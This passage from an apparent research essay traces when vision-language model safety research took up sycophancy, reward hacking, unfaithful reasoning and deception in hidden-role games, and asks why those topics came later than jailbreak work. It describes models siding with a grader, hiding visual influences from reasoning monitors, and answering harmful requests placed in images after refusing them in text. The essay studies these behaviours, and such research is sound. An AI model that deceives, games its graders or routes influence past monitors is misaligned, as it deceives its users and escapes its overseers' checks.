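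The next table compares when researchers took up several of these topics. Earlier VLM studies may exist, and at least one benchmark had tested deception about images before August 2026.

| Topic | Other models | VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | September 2023 |
| Sycophancy | 2022 | August 2024 |
| Unfaithful reasoning | 2023 | May 2025 |
| Debate | 2018 | May 2025 |
| Deception in hidden-role games | 2023 | August 2026 |

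### Why did the agendas differ?

Researchers may have kept the problems and tools of the fields they came from. Most VLM safety papers appeared at machine learning and computer vision conferences, and computer vision researchers had studied adversarial images, poisoned training data and hallucinated objects in captions before chatbots accepted pictures. In their 2026 survey of threats to multimodal models, Li and colleagues compare the topics covered by seven earlier surveys. Six cover jailbreaks, four cover adversarial attacks, four cover poisoning, and one covers hallucination. The comparison has no category for deception or oversight, although this partly reflects the focus of Li and colleagues' own survey.

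However, much safety research on text has a similar focus. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides safety evaluation for language models mainly into toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and truthfulness. Deception and oversight mainly concern alignment researchers, so comparing VLM research only with their work exaggerates how much it differs from safety research on text. The home-field explanation also fits interpretability poorly, because computer vision had interpretability tools and VLM safety researchers made little use of them.

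Another possible reason is that outside researchers could examine only small open models in detail. This does not explain the delay in studying sycophancy or reward hacking, because LLaVA, one of those models, showed both. It is a more plausible explanation for unfaithful reasoning, because Balasubramanian and colleagues saw a clear difference between text and image cues only in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and no such VLMs existed in 2023. Deception by agents also requires capable models, and even 2026 models could not play Among Us from a first-person view alone.

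Jailbreaks are simple to score, which makes papers easy to compare and perhaps easier to publish. The rate at which a model hallucinates or gives in to its user is just as simple to measure, so ease of scoring cannot explain why sycophancy received attention later. It may help explain why deception did, since Ahn and colleagues had to annotate 48 game logs step by step and define 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour before another model could count them. However, a lack of capable models would explain the order in which topics appeared equally well.

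Finally, researchers concerned with catastrophic risks may have thought that images added little to them. OpenAI took this view of weapons risks when it released GPT-4V. The same argument could apply to deception, because a model that plans to mislead people would presumably plan in words, where text-based tests could detect it. The results of Balasubramanian and colleagues count against this, because they suggest that models are less likely to mention the influence of an image than that of text. A person or program monitoring a model's written reasoning would then miss visual influences more often. That could matter for agents that work from screenshots, though the evidence so far comes from a small test about which object is closer.

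### Is the split only one of labels?

Almost every frontier model now accepts images, so a study of deception or reward hacking in such a model is a study of a VLM, even if every prompt is text. Højmark and colleagues, for example, examined o3, which can take images. If developers train a model on text and images together, the same process shapes its behaviour with both. On this view, multimodal research did not leave these questions aside, because other researchers studied them in the same models and had no reason to put "vision" in the title.

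Jailbreak research offers some support for this. In *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe attacks on language models and on multimodal models with essentially the same formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x P(M(x) = y_{\text{attack}})$$

The attacker looks for the input $x^*$ that is most likely to make model $M$ produce the harmful output $y_{\text{attack}}$. For a multimodal model, $x$ may include images or video as well as text.

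Despite the shared formula, a model can behave differently with text and images. VLMs of 2023 and 2024 often refused a harmful request in text but answered it when it appeared in a picture. The reasoning models of 2025, including commercial systems that routinely accept images, also treated cues in text and images differently. Training one model for both kinds of input may narrow such differences but may not remove them.

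Researchers could check whether text-only results extend to images by repeating text-based alignment tests with the key information in a picture. In a test like that of Højmark and colleagues, the grader's preferences could appear in a screenshot instead of a sentence. If the model behaved the same way in both versions, the missing multimodal study would have added little. If it sided with the grader more often in one version, or was less open about doing so, the text-only result would describe only part of the model's behavior.
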